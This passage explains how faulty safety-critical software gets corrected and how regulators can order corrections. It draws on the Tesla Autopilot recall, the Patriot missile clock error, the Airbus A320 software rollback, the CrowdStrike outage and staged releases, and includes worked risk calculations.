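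Frequent software releases also make it harder to collect enough miles on the repaired version. If a company releases a version every four weeks and its fleet drives 2 million miles a week, each version covers 8 million miles, which can only show that failures occur less than once in about 2.7 million miles. To reach 15 million, the company has to add miles driven by earlier versions. That is reasonable if the later changes cannot affect the repaired behavior, but Waymo's school bus failures began with a change to how the software predicted other road users, which its engineers may not have expected to affect how the cars responded to school buses. Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They recommended making small changes and keeping safety functions separate so that a change elsewhere is less likely to interfere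 with them.

A company can keep older evidence useful by repeating the relevant tests on every version. If a replay of all 3,000 recorded encounters with school buses shows the new version making the same decisions as the old one, the company has more reason to count those encounters as evidence about the new version. But the replay cannot show what the new version would do in an encounter that neither version has had.

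Miles driven without a reported failure count as evidence for a repair only if the company would have heard about a failure. If it learns of half of all failures, it needs twice as many of these miles to reach the same conclusion.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's recall of December 2023 illustrates most of these difficulties. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Although it is a driver-assistance system and not an autonomous one, Tesla had to correct the rules that determine when its software warns an inattentive driver and when it lets people use Autopilot.

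NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the original investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. NHTSA found 467 of them relevant:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example because the road was wet.
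- In 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and the car left the road.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, it had been visible for at least five seconds, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it took over.

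Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) noted that Tesla did not agree with these findings. The company nevertheless recalled 2,031,220 vehicles on 12 December 2023 for an over-the-air update. The update enlarged the warnings on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and required more attention near traffic controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. A new optional setting made an accidental steering override switch off the cruise control as well, so that the car slowed noticeably.

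On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a new one into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update and the agency's preliminary tests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) reports that twenty cars with the update had crashed: nine in frontal collisions, six on slippery roads and five after an accidental override. It also reports that the agency's test centre covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began. The new setting for accidental overrides was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving.

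Koopman told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy". The covered-camera tests support him on the warnings, at least under that condition. The 20 crashes are harder to interpret. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds from August 2022 to August 2023, before the recall, or about four a week. At that rate, there would have been about 75 to 80 in the 19 weeks between the recall and the new investigation. This comparison does not show that the update prevented three quarters of them, because cars received it gradually, the count of 20 was preliminary, and nobody outside Tesla knew how many miles drivers had covered with Autopilot on.

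Frontal collisions made up 45% of the relevant crashes both before and after the recall, and the shares of the other two kinds changed by only about a percentage point. This suggests that the update did not mainly prevent one kind of crash, since that kind's share should then have fallen. The evidence is weak because there were only 20 crashes and the mix had varied during the original investigation.

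NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update, so that the two groups could be properly compared. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the optional setting would prevent. It is worth asking any company for such a prediction before a repair, because without one almost any later figure can look like success.

Even a comparison of cars with and without the recall update has problems. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, which might explain a fall in crashes. It later changed the sensitivity of the new driver monitoring. The group without the recall update also shrank quickly. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), about 90% of the cars had the update by 1 May 2024 and almost 99% by January 2026. Owners who had not installed it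 may also drive differently from those who had.

Tesla does not learn of every crash, because its cars mostly report those that set off airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar devices. NHTSA found that airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes police record. If a company learned of only 18% of failures, it would need about 83 million miles without a reported failure to show what 15 million would show if it learned of them all.

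Replay is also of limited use for this repair because a recording cannot show how a driver would have reacted to a larger warning. Tesla would have to test that with people, and NHTSA asked whether it had. It is unclear whether the agency has since reached a conclusion.

Another Tesla investigation ended with better evidence that a repair had worked. NHTSA had received about 300 complaints of cars braking for no reason when it began investigating in 2022, the year Tesla released updates to address the problem. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) gives 45 reported incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the case closed in July. Some owners may have stopped complaining because the problem was no longer in the news, but such a large fall over several years would be hard to explain if the updates had no effect. NHTSA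 cautioned that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

### Releasing now or testing first

While engineers collect evidence, the fleet has to run on one version or another. Suppose the old fault causes failures at rate r₀, and the repair removes it with probability p. With probability q, the repair also adds a new fault with rate r₁. If the company releases it, the expected failure rate is

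(1 − p) × r₀ + q × r₁

This is lower than r₀ when q × r₁ is less than p × r₀. If the new failures would be more or less harmful than the old ones, each rate should be multiplied by the average harm per failure.

For example, suppose the old fault causes 0.2 failures per million miles. The repair has an 80% chance of removing it and a 10% chance of adding a fault that causes one failure per million miles. Then p × r₀ is 0.16 and q × r₁ is 0.1, so the release lowers the expected rate from 0.2 to 0.14. If the possible new fault were twice as frequent, q × r₁ would be 0.2, which exceeds p × r₀, and the company should keep the old version for now.

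If a repair passes this test, releasing it immediately is better than keeping the old rule, but testing it before release may be better still. Suppose engineers could find most new faults in three weeks of tests and reduce q from 10% to 2%. The company could also restrict its cars during those weeks so that they avoid three quarters of the situations that trigger the old fault. The table gives the expected failures over ten weeks at 2 million miles a week, assuming nobody corrects any remaining fault during that time.

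| Choice | Weeks 1 to 3 | Weeks 4 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old rule | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Release at once | 0.84 | 1.96 | 2.8 |
| Test for three weeks, then release | 1.2 | 0.84 | 2.04 |
| Restrict and test for three weeks, then release | 0.3 | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Restricted operation does best here because it reduces the risk during testing. Each week of testing adds 0.4 expected failures without the restriction and 0.1 with it. Keeping the restriction permanently would be slightly safer than lifting it after the repair, since the restricted cars fail 0.05 times per million miles and the repaired ones 0.06. The company has to weigh that difference against the trips it cannot offer under the restriction.

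The result also depends on how long a new fault would remain in use. If the company notices the first new failure and can return to the old version at once, an immediate release leads to about 1.2 expected failures over the ten weeks, nearly as few as with restriction and testing. To do this, staff must recognise the failure, attribute it to the update and act quickly. Even a quick rollback cannot prevent the first new failure, which could be fatal.

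The hardest number to estimate is r₁. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the damage a bad fix can do to reliability is "unbounded", and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without a new failure. But the company may not need to run it for long. In the example, release is better than keeping the old rule as long as a new fault would cause fewer than 1.6 failures per million miles (0.16 / 0.1). By the rule of three, about 1.9 million miles without a new failure is enough to show that the rate is below this limit. A quarter of the fleet would drive this far in just under four weeks, half the time the whole fleet needs to show that the old fault has gone.

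A record of past repairs can help to estimate p, though less than engineers might hope. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a method will succeed again after succeeding in all n attempts at (n + 1)/(n + 2), if nothing else is known. After eight successful repairs, the ninth therefore has a 90% chance of success, provided that it resembles the others and they really did succeed.

For very rare faults, the best choice may be to leave the rule alone until the next planned release. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. They add that in some old systems, another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. If the old fault causes one failure in 100 million miles and p and q stay at 80% and 10%, the company would need about 37.5 million miles without a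 failure, or 19 weeks with the whole fleet, to show that the repair is worth releasing. Over that distance, the old fault would cause 0.4 failures on average. If those failures would be severe, restricting the system to avoid the trigger is probably a better first response than a hurried repair.

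## How do corrections reach every machine, and who can order them?

A correction protects no one until someone installs it. In February 1991, a software fault kept one of the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries from firing at an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The Army had already corrected the fault, but the new software did not reach the battery's base until the next day.

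### The Patriot at Dhahran

A Patriot battery tracked a missile by predicting where it would be next and then looking only at that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second from the moment it was switched on. To convert the count into seconds, the computer used numbers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the result was slightly too small, and the error grew with the count. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, the auditors who work for Congress, gives the effect:

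| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

The error had mattered little before the Gulf War because the Army had designed the Patriot to move often, run for only a few hours at each site, and defend against aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound. During the war, the batteries stayed in one place, ran for days and faced Scud missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

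On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours of running. The data came from recorders connected to the Israeli batteries. American commanders did not use recorders because they feared that these might shut the system down. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours, when a Patriot could no longer track a Scud. Nobody in the office did this calculation, because officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time.

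The Army released corrected software for its Patriot missile batteries on 16 February 1991. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't say how long that was. Four days later, a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached. The battery looked in the wrong place and did not fire, and the Scud hit a barracks. The corrected software arrived the next day. Army officials told GAO that delivery had taken ten days because they had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

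Restarting a battery was also an interim remedy that needed no transport. It took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the battery's clock to zero. If the message of 21 February had told crews to restart every eight hours, the shift would have stayed at or below 20%. The Scud might still have got through, because a battery can track a missile and fail to hit it, but the battery would have had a chance to fire. Officials had all the information they needed to write that instruction ten days before the message went out.

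### Six thousand aircraft in a weekend

Airbus and the aviation regulators distributed a correction much faster in November 2025. On 30 October, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot corrected this after four or five seconds, according to a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. The A320 lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

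Airbus suspected a computer that controls the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up and down. On 28 November it told airlines to go back from version L104 to the earlier L103+. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this compulsory the same day. Airlines had to make the change "before next flight", a deadline that EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) repeats, but they could fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to get it to a workshop.

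About 3,000 A320-family aircraft were in the air when Airbus sent its instruction, according to CTV News' *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident*. Around 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the family in service, potentially needed the change. By 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed it.

The work took two to three hours per aircraft, according to *Global airlines race to fix jets as Airbus apologizes following A320 recall* (Kelly, Ganapavaram and Hepher, 2025). Finding the affected aircraft was harder. *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus* (ARY News, 2025) reported that Airbus's alert did not list serial numbers and that the company lacked a complete, current record of which version each aircraft was running. Engineers spent about a day narrowing the list, and several airlines then found they had fewer affected jets than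 they had feared. In the United States, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (FAA, 2026) covers 2,007 aircraft, but the agency estimates that only about 550 may have needed the change.

Mechanics install this software by cable from a device called a data loader, which they carry into the cockpit. Keeping the computer off the network protects it from hackers, but it also means an airline can update only as many aircraft at once as it has loaders. At least one major airline didn't have enough loaders. If an airline has 60 affected aircraft and 4 loaders, and each aircraft takes three hours, the work takes 45 hours even around the clock.

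Some aircraft, mostly older ones, needed a different computer. Airbus first estimated that there were about 1,000 of them and then told airlines the number would be lower. These aircraft apparently had the same fault as the others. EASA lists one version of the L104 computer that accepts new software from a data loader and one that does not. Spriggs (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggested on an engineers' mailing list that mechanics have to replace the whole unit on older jets just to change the program. Airlines therefore needed spare computers as well as time, and the Colombian airline Avianca stopped selling tickets for dates up to 8 December.

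The cause is still uncertain. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls depend on. SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre, found no burst of solar particles on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible (*Single Event Upset*). Either could flip a bit in the computer's memory. According to the French notice, the drop probably happened while control was switching from one of these computers to another, which is compatible with a flipped bit but does not require one. Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which makes the computers, and allege that the airline knew of problems with them (AirlineGeeks, *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*). No court has ruled on this. In July 2026 EASA still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", though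 it also wrote, in a notice about the new directive, that a software update had introduced the susceptibility.

The regulators did not need to know which particle was responsible, because the older version apparently lacked the weakness. They also acted before they had proof. The 737 MAX had stayed in service for more than four months after its first crash, whereas the A320s had to stop flying after one incident with minor injuries.

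Most of the delay came before the directive. For 29 days, aircraft with L104 kept flying while Airbus tested possible explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. On 11 November a solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level, the highest in almost 20 years, according to SIDC. If radiation was the trigger, the fleet was at greatest risk that day, two and a half weeks before anyone told the airlines.

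### When the correction is the danger

A company that can update every machine within an hour can also break them all that quickly. CrowdStrike, a US security company, makes software that watches its customers' computers and blocks attacks. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, it sent Windows machines a small update to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company was relying on tests from March. The new file made the program read memory outside its permitted range, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after sending it, Computer Weekly reported in *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

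By then about 8.5 million machines had received it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts this at less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. The machines restarted, loaded the file and crashed again, a cycle that TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* calls "reboot loops". They often couldn't stay online long enough to download a correction, so somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file. Microsoft released a USB tool to help with this, according to Rigby's *Microsoft Says 8.5 Million Windows Devices Impacted by CrowdStrike Incident*.

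Assuming 15 minutes per machine, the repairs took more than two million hours of work. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after a release that lasted little more than an hour.

The company quickly rolled back the file on its own servers, but this only protected machines that had not yet downloaded it. A device can protect itself by keeping the old version in a separate part of its memory and automatically switching back whenever the new one fails to start. This doesn't help when an update starts normally and then makes a car stop in the wrong place.

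### Staged release

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group of machines first, waits, and sends it to more only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of those 8.5 million machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists additional deployment stages and checks among the changes the company made afterwards.

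Machines in the later groups keep the old fault while they wait for the correction. Suppose a robotaxi company sends an update to 1% of its cars immediately, to 10% after two days, to 50% after five and to the rest after eight. The average car then waits 6.2 days. If the fleet drives two million miles a week and the old fault causes one failure per five million miles, the delay would lead to about 0.35 more failures.

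Now suppose that one update in 20 contains a new fault that makes a car stop in traffic every 1,000 miles. If every car gets such an update on the same day, there will be about 286 stoppages before the next morning, compared with about three if only 1% of cars get it. Across all updates, good and bad, staging prevents an average of about 14 stoppages per update on the first day alone. Staging is worth the delay unless one failure of the old rule does as much harm as 40 stopped cars.

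Waiting may well do that much harm if the fault can kill somebody. The company can then shorten the stages or restrict the cars that are still waiting, for example by keeping them off freeways until they receive the correction. The restriction prevents much of the harm that waiting could do, so a company that has contained a fault can release the correction more carefully.

A company that stages an update should also treat silence from the first group as a failure until somebody has checked, because a crashed computer cannot report that it has crashed. The first group should resemble the rest of the machines. If a robotaxi company always starts with its cars in Phoenix, it won't learn how the update handles rain.

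### Copies that nobody can recall

Ownership affects how many machines a correction reaches. Waymo owns its cars and could restrict the whole fleet on the day one drove into a flood. Tesla's customers own theirs, and some still hadn't installed the 2023 Autopilot update two years later, although it didn't require a workshop visit. Airbus doesn't own the aircraft that airlines operate either, but an airline isn't allowed to fly an aircraft without a compulsory correction.

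Corrections are hardest to deliver when a language model's developer has published the weights. Anyone can download the file, retrain it for another purpose and publish the result under a new name. The developer can release a corrected version, but old copies do not update automatically, and nobody has a list of who is running which version. In April 2024, for example, a Microsoft research team published the weights of its WizardLM-2 model and removed them within about a day, explaining that the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then, people had already copied and reposted the files.

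A website that hosts models can delete a faulty one, which slows its spread. Companies that built the model into a product can switch to the corrected version, and most of them probably will if the fault embarrasses them. But somebody who wants the faulty behavior has no reason to switch. An announcement and a new file may be enough for a failure such as invented citations, but they are not enough for a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon, so the developer has to find that fault before publication.

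### Who can order a correction

Regulators differ in whether they can force a correction, stop the machines in the meantime, or block an update until someone has checked it.

| Authority or law | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, for US vehicles | Order a recall, or investigate whether a completed one worked | Does not stop the vehicles in the meantime |
| US states | Restrict or suspend a driverless permit | Only on their own roads |
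| EASA and the FAA, for aircraft | Forbid further flights until the airline makes the correction | Depends on the agency's willingness to use it |
| UN Regulation 156, for vehicle updates | Require approval before certain updates | Does not apply in the United States |
| FDA, for US medical devices | Order a recall, or approve future changes in advance | Covers only software that counts as a device |
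| EU AI Act | Require correction, withdrawal or recall | Duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU product liability directive | Make manufacturers pay for harm, including harm from a missing safety update | Works only after harm has occurred |

An airworthiness directive is the strongest of these powers, because it applies to the operator as well as the manufacturer. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments first. The FAA used a "good cause" exception to send its A320 directive straight to the airlines on 28 November. It published the text on 5 January and accepted comments until 19 February, long after most of the aircraft had returned to service.

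Under US vehicle law, a manufacturer that decides a vehicle has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and offer owners a free remedy. If it refuses, NHTSA must investigate and give the company a hearing before issuing an order, which the company can fight in court. So most recalls are formally voluntary, even those that follow months of pressure from the agency. Owners can usually keep driving recalled cars because millions of people need them to get to work. That reason hardly applies to a robotaxi fleet, which belongs to the manufacturer or its partner and whose passengers can take a taxi with a driver. A power to forbid further trips until a fleet is corrected would be a reasonable addition to the recall law.

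States that require permits have something close to that power. California used it against Cruise in 2023 and to bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026. Since July 2026, a California law has also let emergency officials send robotaxi companies an electronic message that marks an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. This lets people at the scene order containment without waiting for the company to agree.

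The National Transportation Safety Board investigates and makes recommendations, but it cannot order corrections. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the board's final report on the school bus cases to take 12 to 24 months. He adds that the board has rated NHTSA's responses to several of its recommendations on automated vehicles, some dating back to 2015, as unacceptable.

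### Approval before release

Other laws can delay a correction to make sure it is safe. UN Regulation 156, which the EU and several other countries apply, requires a carmaker to have an approved system for managing updates. The carmaker must be able to identify the software on each vehicle, information that Airbus lacked. It must also check that an update is compatible with the vehicle, tell the owner what it changes, and make sure that a failed installation leaves the vehicle in a safe state. If the update affects a function that the authorities approved when they admitted the model, such as braking or steering, the carmaker needs their approval before sending it out. In the EU, the regulation has covered all new vehicles since July 2024.

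In the United States, a company can change overnight how a car brakes without anyone's approval, as long as the car still meets federal standards. This allowed Waymo to send its school bus update within a week of deciding on it, and also to send the August release that caused the problem.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to avoid this trade-off for medical AI. When a manufacturer first applies for approval, it can submit a plan describing which changes it intends to make later, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Congress gave the agency this power in 2022, and the FDA completed its main guidance on it in December 2024.

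For a program that warns of sepsis, a plan might allow retraining on a hospital's own patients if the new version still detects at least 80% of cases in a fixed test and gives no more false alarms than the old one. A version that detects 78% would need more work or a new application. Such a plan suits corrections that the manufacturer can foresee. It would have covered retraining on recent cases when COVID-19 changed the patients in US hospitals. An unforeseen fault may require a change outside the plan, and the company then has to go through the ordinary review even though the correction is urgent.

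### The European duties and their dates

The EU AI Act requires a provider who has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks its rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and to inform the companies that use it. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

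According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Cars and aircraft remain largely under separate rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers and to require them to restrict or recall a model, though it cannot retrieve published weights from private computers.

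The new product liability directive may influence companies sooner. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that member states must pass by the same date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable if a product becomes dangerous because the manufacturer did not supply a necessary safety update while it still controlled the software. A better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a company should have less reason to fear that releasing a correction will count against it in court. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable, so its customers have somebody to sue even if the original developer has lost track of the copies.

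### Austin's request

None of these powers helped the Austin schools much in November 2025. In one of the 19 cases the district had counted, a pupil had just crossed in front of the Waymo car and was still in the road, according to the district's letter in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*. The district wanted the cars off the road for about eight hours each school day but could not order this, because Texas law has barred local authorities from regulating driverless cars since 2017.

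Waymo refused, Koopman reports. If its updated cars were already better than human drivers around school buses, as the company claimed, parking them would have put more human drivers on the road at those hours and might have made children less safe. But when the district's letter reached the regulator, Waymo had no more than a week of school days with the finished update, which is far too little to establish a rate of rare violations. Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', but his figure is also uncertain because he doesn't have the company's data on how many buses its cars met.

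A reader commenting on Koopman's article objected that driverless cars might be worth having even if they did worse in some rare situations, as long as they prevented many deaths overall. This is a good argument against a ban but a weaker one against the district's request, because Waymo could have kept running its service during the other sixteen hours of the day and in the school holidays. The 12 January incident happened during the hours when the district had asked Waymo not to operate. Koopman also mentions alternatives, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the apps that show where school buses are.

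Waymo alone decided whether its evidence was good enough to justify keeping its cars on the road. Koopman proposes that people outside the company should have a say in such decisions, and that states should give driverless systems penalty points, as they do human drivers. He argues that a person who had passed dozens of stopped school buses would probably have lost their licence, but he could see no consequence for Waymo from any state. California's freeway ban came later and concerned a different failure. A points system would need to account for fleet size, because 3,000 cars will collect more points than one driver even if each car drives better. States could count violations per thousand encounters with a school bus, which would also require companies to publish the number of encounters.

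### Are software recalls worth keeping?

Companies have complained for years that the recall procedure suits software badly. When Tesla had to recall its driver-assistance software in February 2023, Elon Musk wrote that calling an over-the-air update a "recall" was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". He had a point about the word, since it makes people think of a trip to the dealer. Companies also argue that a robotaxi company may release new software every few weeks, and many releases make some situation slightly safer. If each improvement counted as the remedy for a defect, the company would file recalls constantly, and the public would stop paying attention. A company might also delay a small improvement to avoid the headlines.

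The procedure is also slow compared with the software, and a company may file its recall only after every car has the update.

Critics answer that the filing is almost the only public account of the fault. Waymo finished its school bus update before filing a recall. A week later, Topka asked whether it planned to file one "for the fix", and it did so in December. Without the filing, outsiders would not know that a conflict between two rules had caused the failures or that a particular release had triggered them. NHTSA would also have had no completed recall to examine when the violations continued. Koopman counts two failed repairs by early 2026 and asks how anyone can trust the next announcement that the problem is solved.

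The critics have the better case, but the filings need to contain more. Waymo and Zoox left the cause blank in some of their filings, and Zoox did not describe its tests. A useful software filing would give the affected versions, the situation that triggers the fault, the test results for the correction, and how often the cars encounter that situation, so that others can check whether failures become rarer. Companies should file when they first restrict the cars and add the remedy later.

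To spare companies needless filings, NHTSA could limit the duty to faults that have led to a crash, a traffic violation or a restriction on the fleet. The duty would then cover the school bus, flooding and freeway updates, however NHTSA classifies them, but not an update that makes braking a little smoother.
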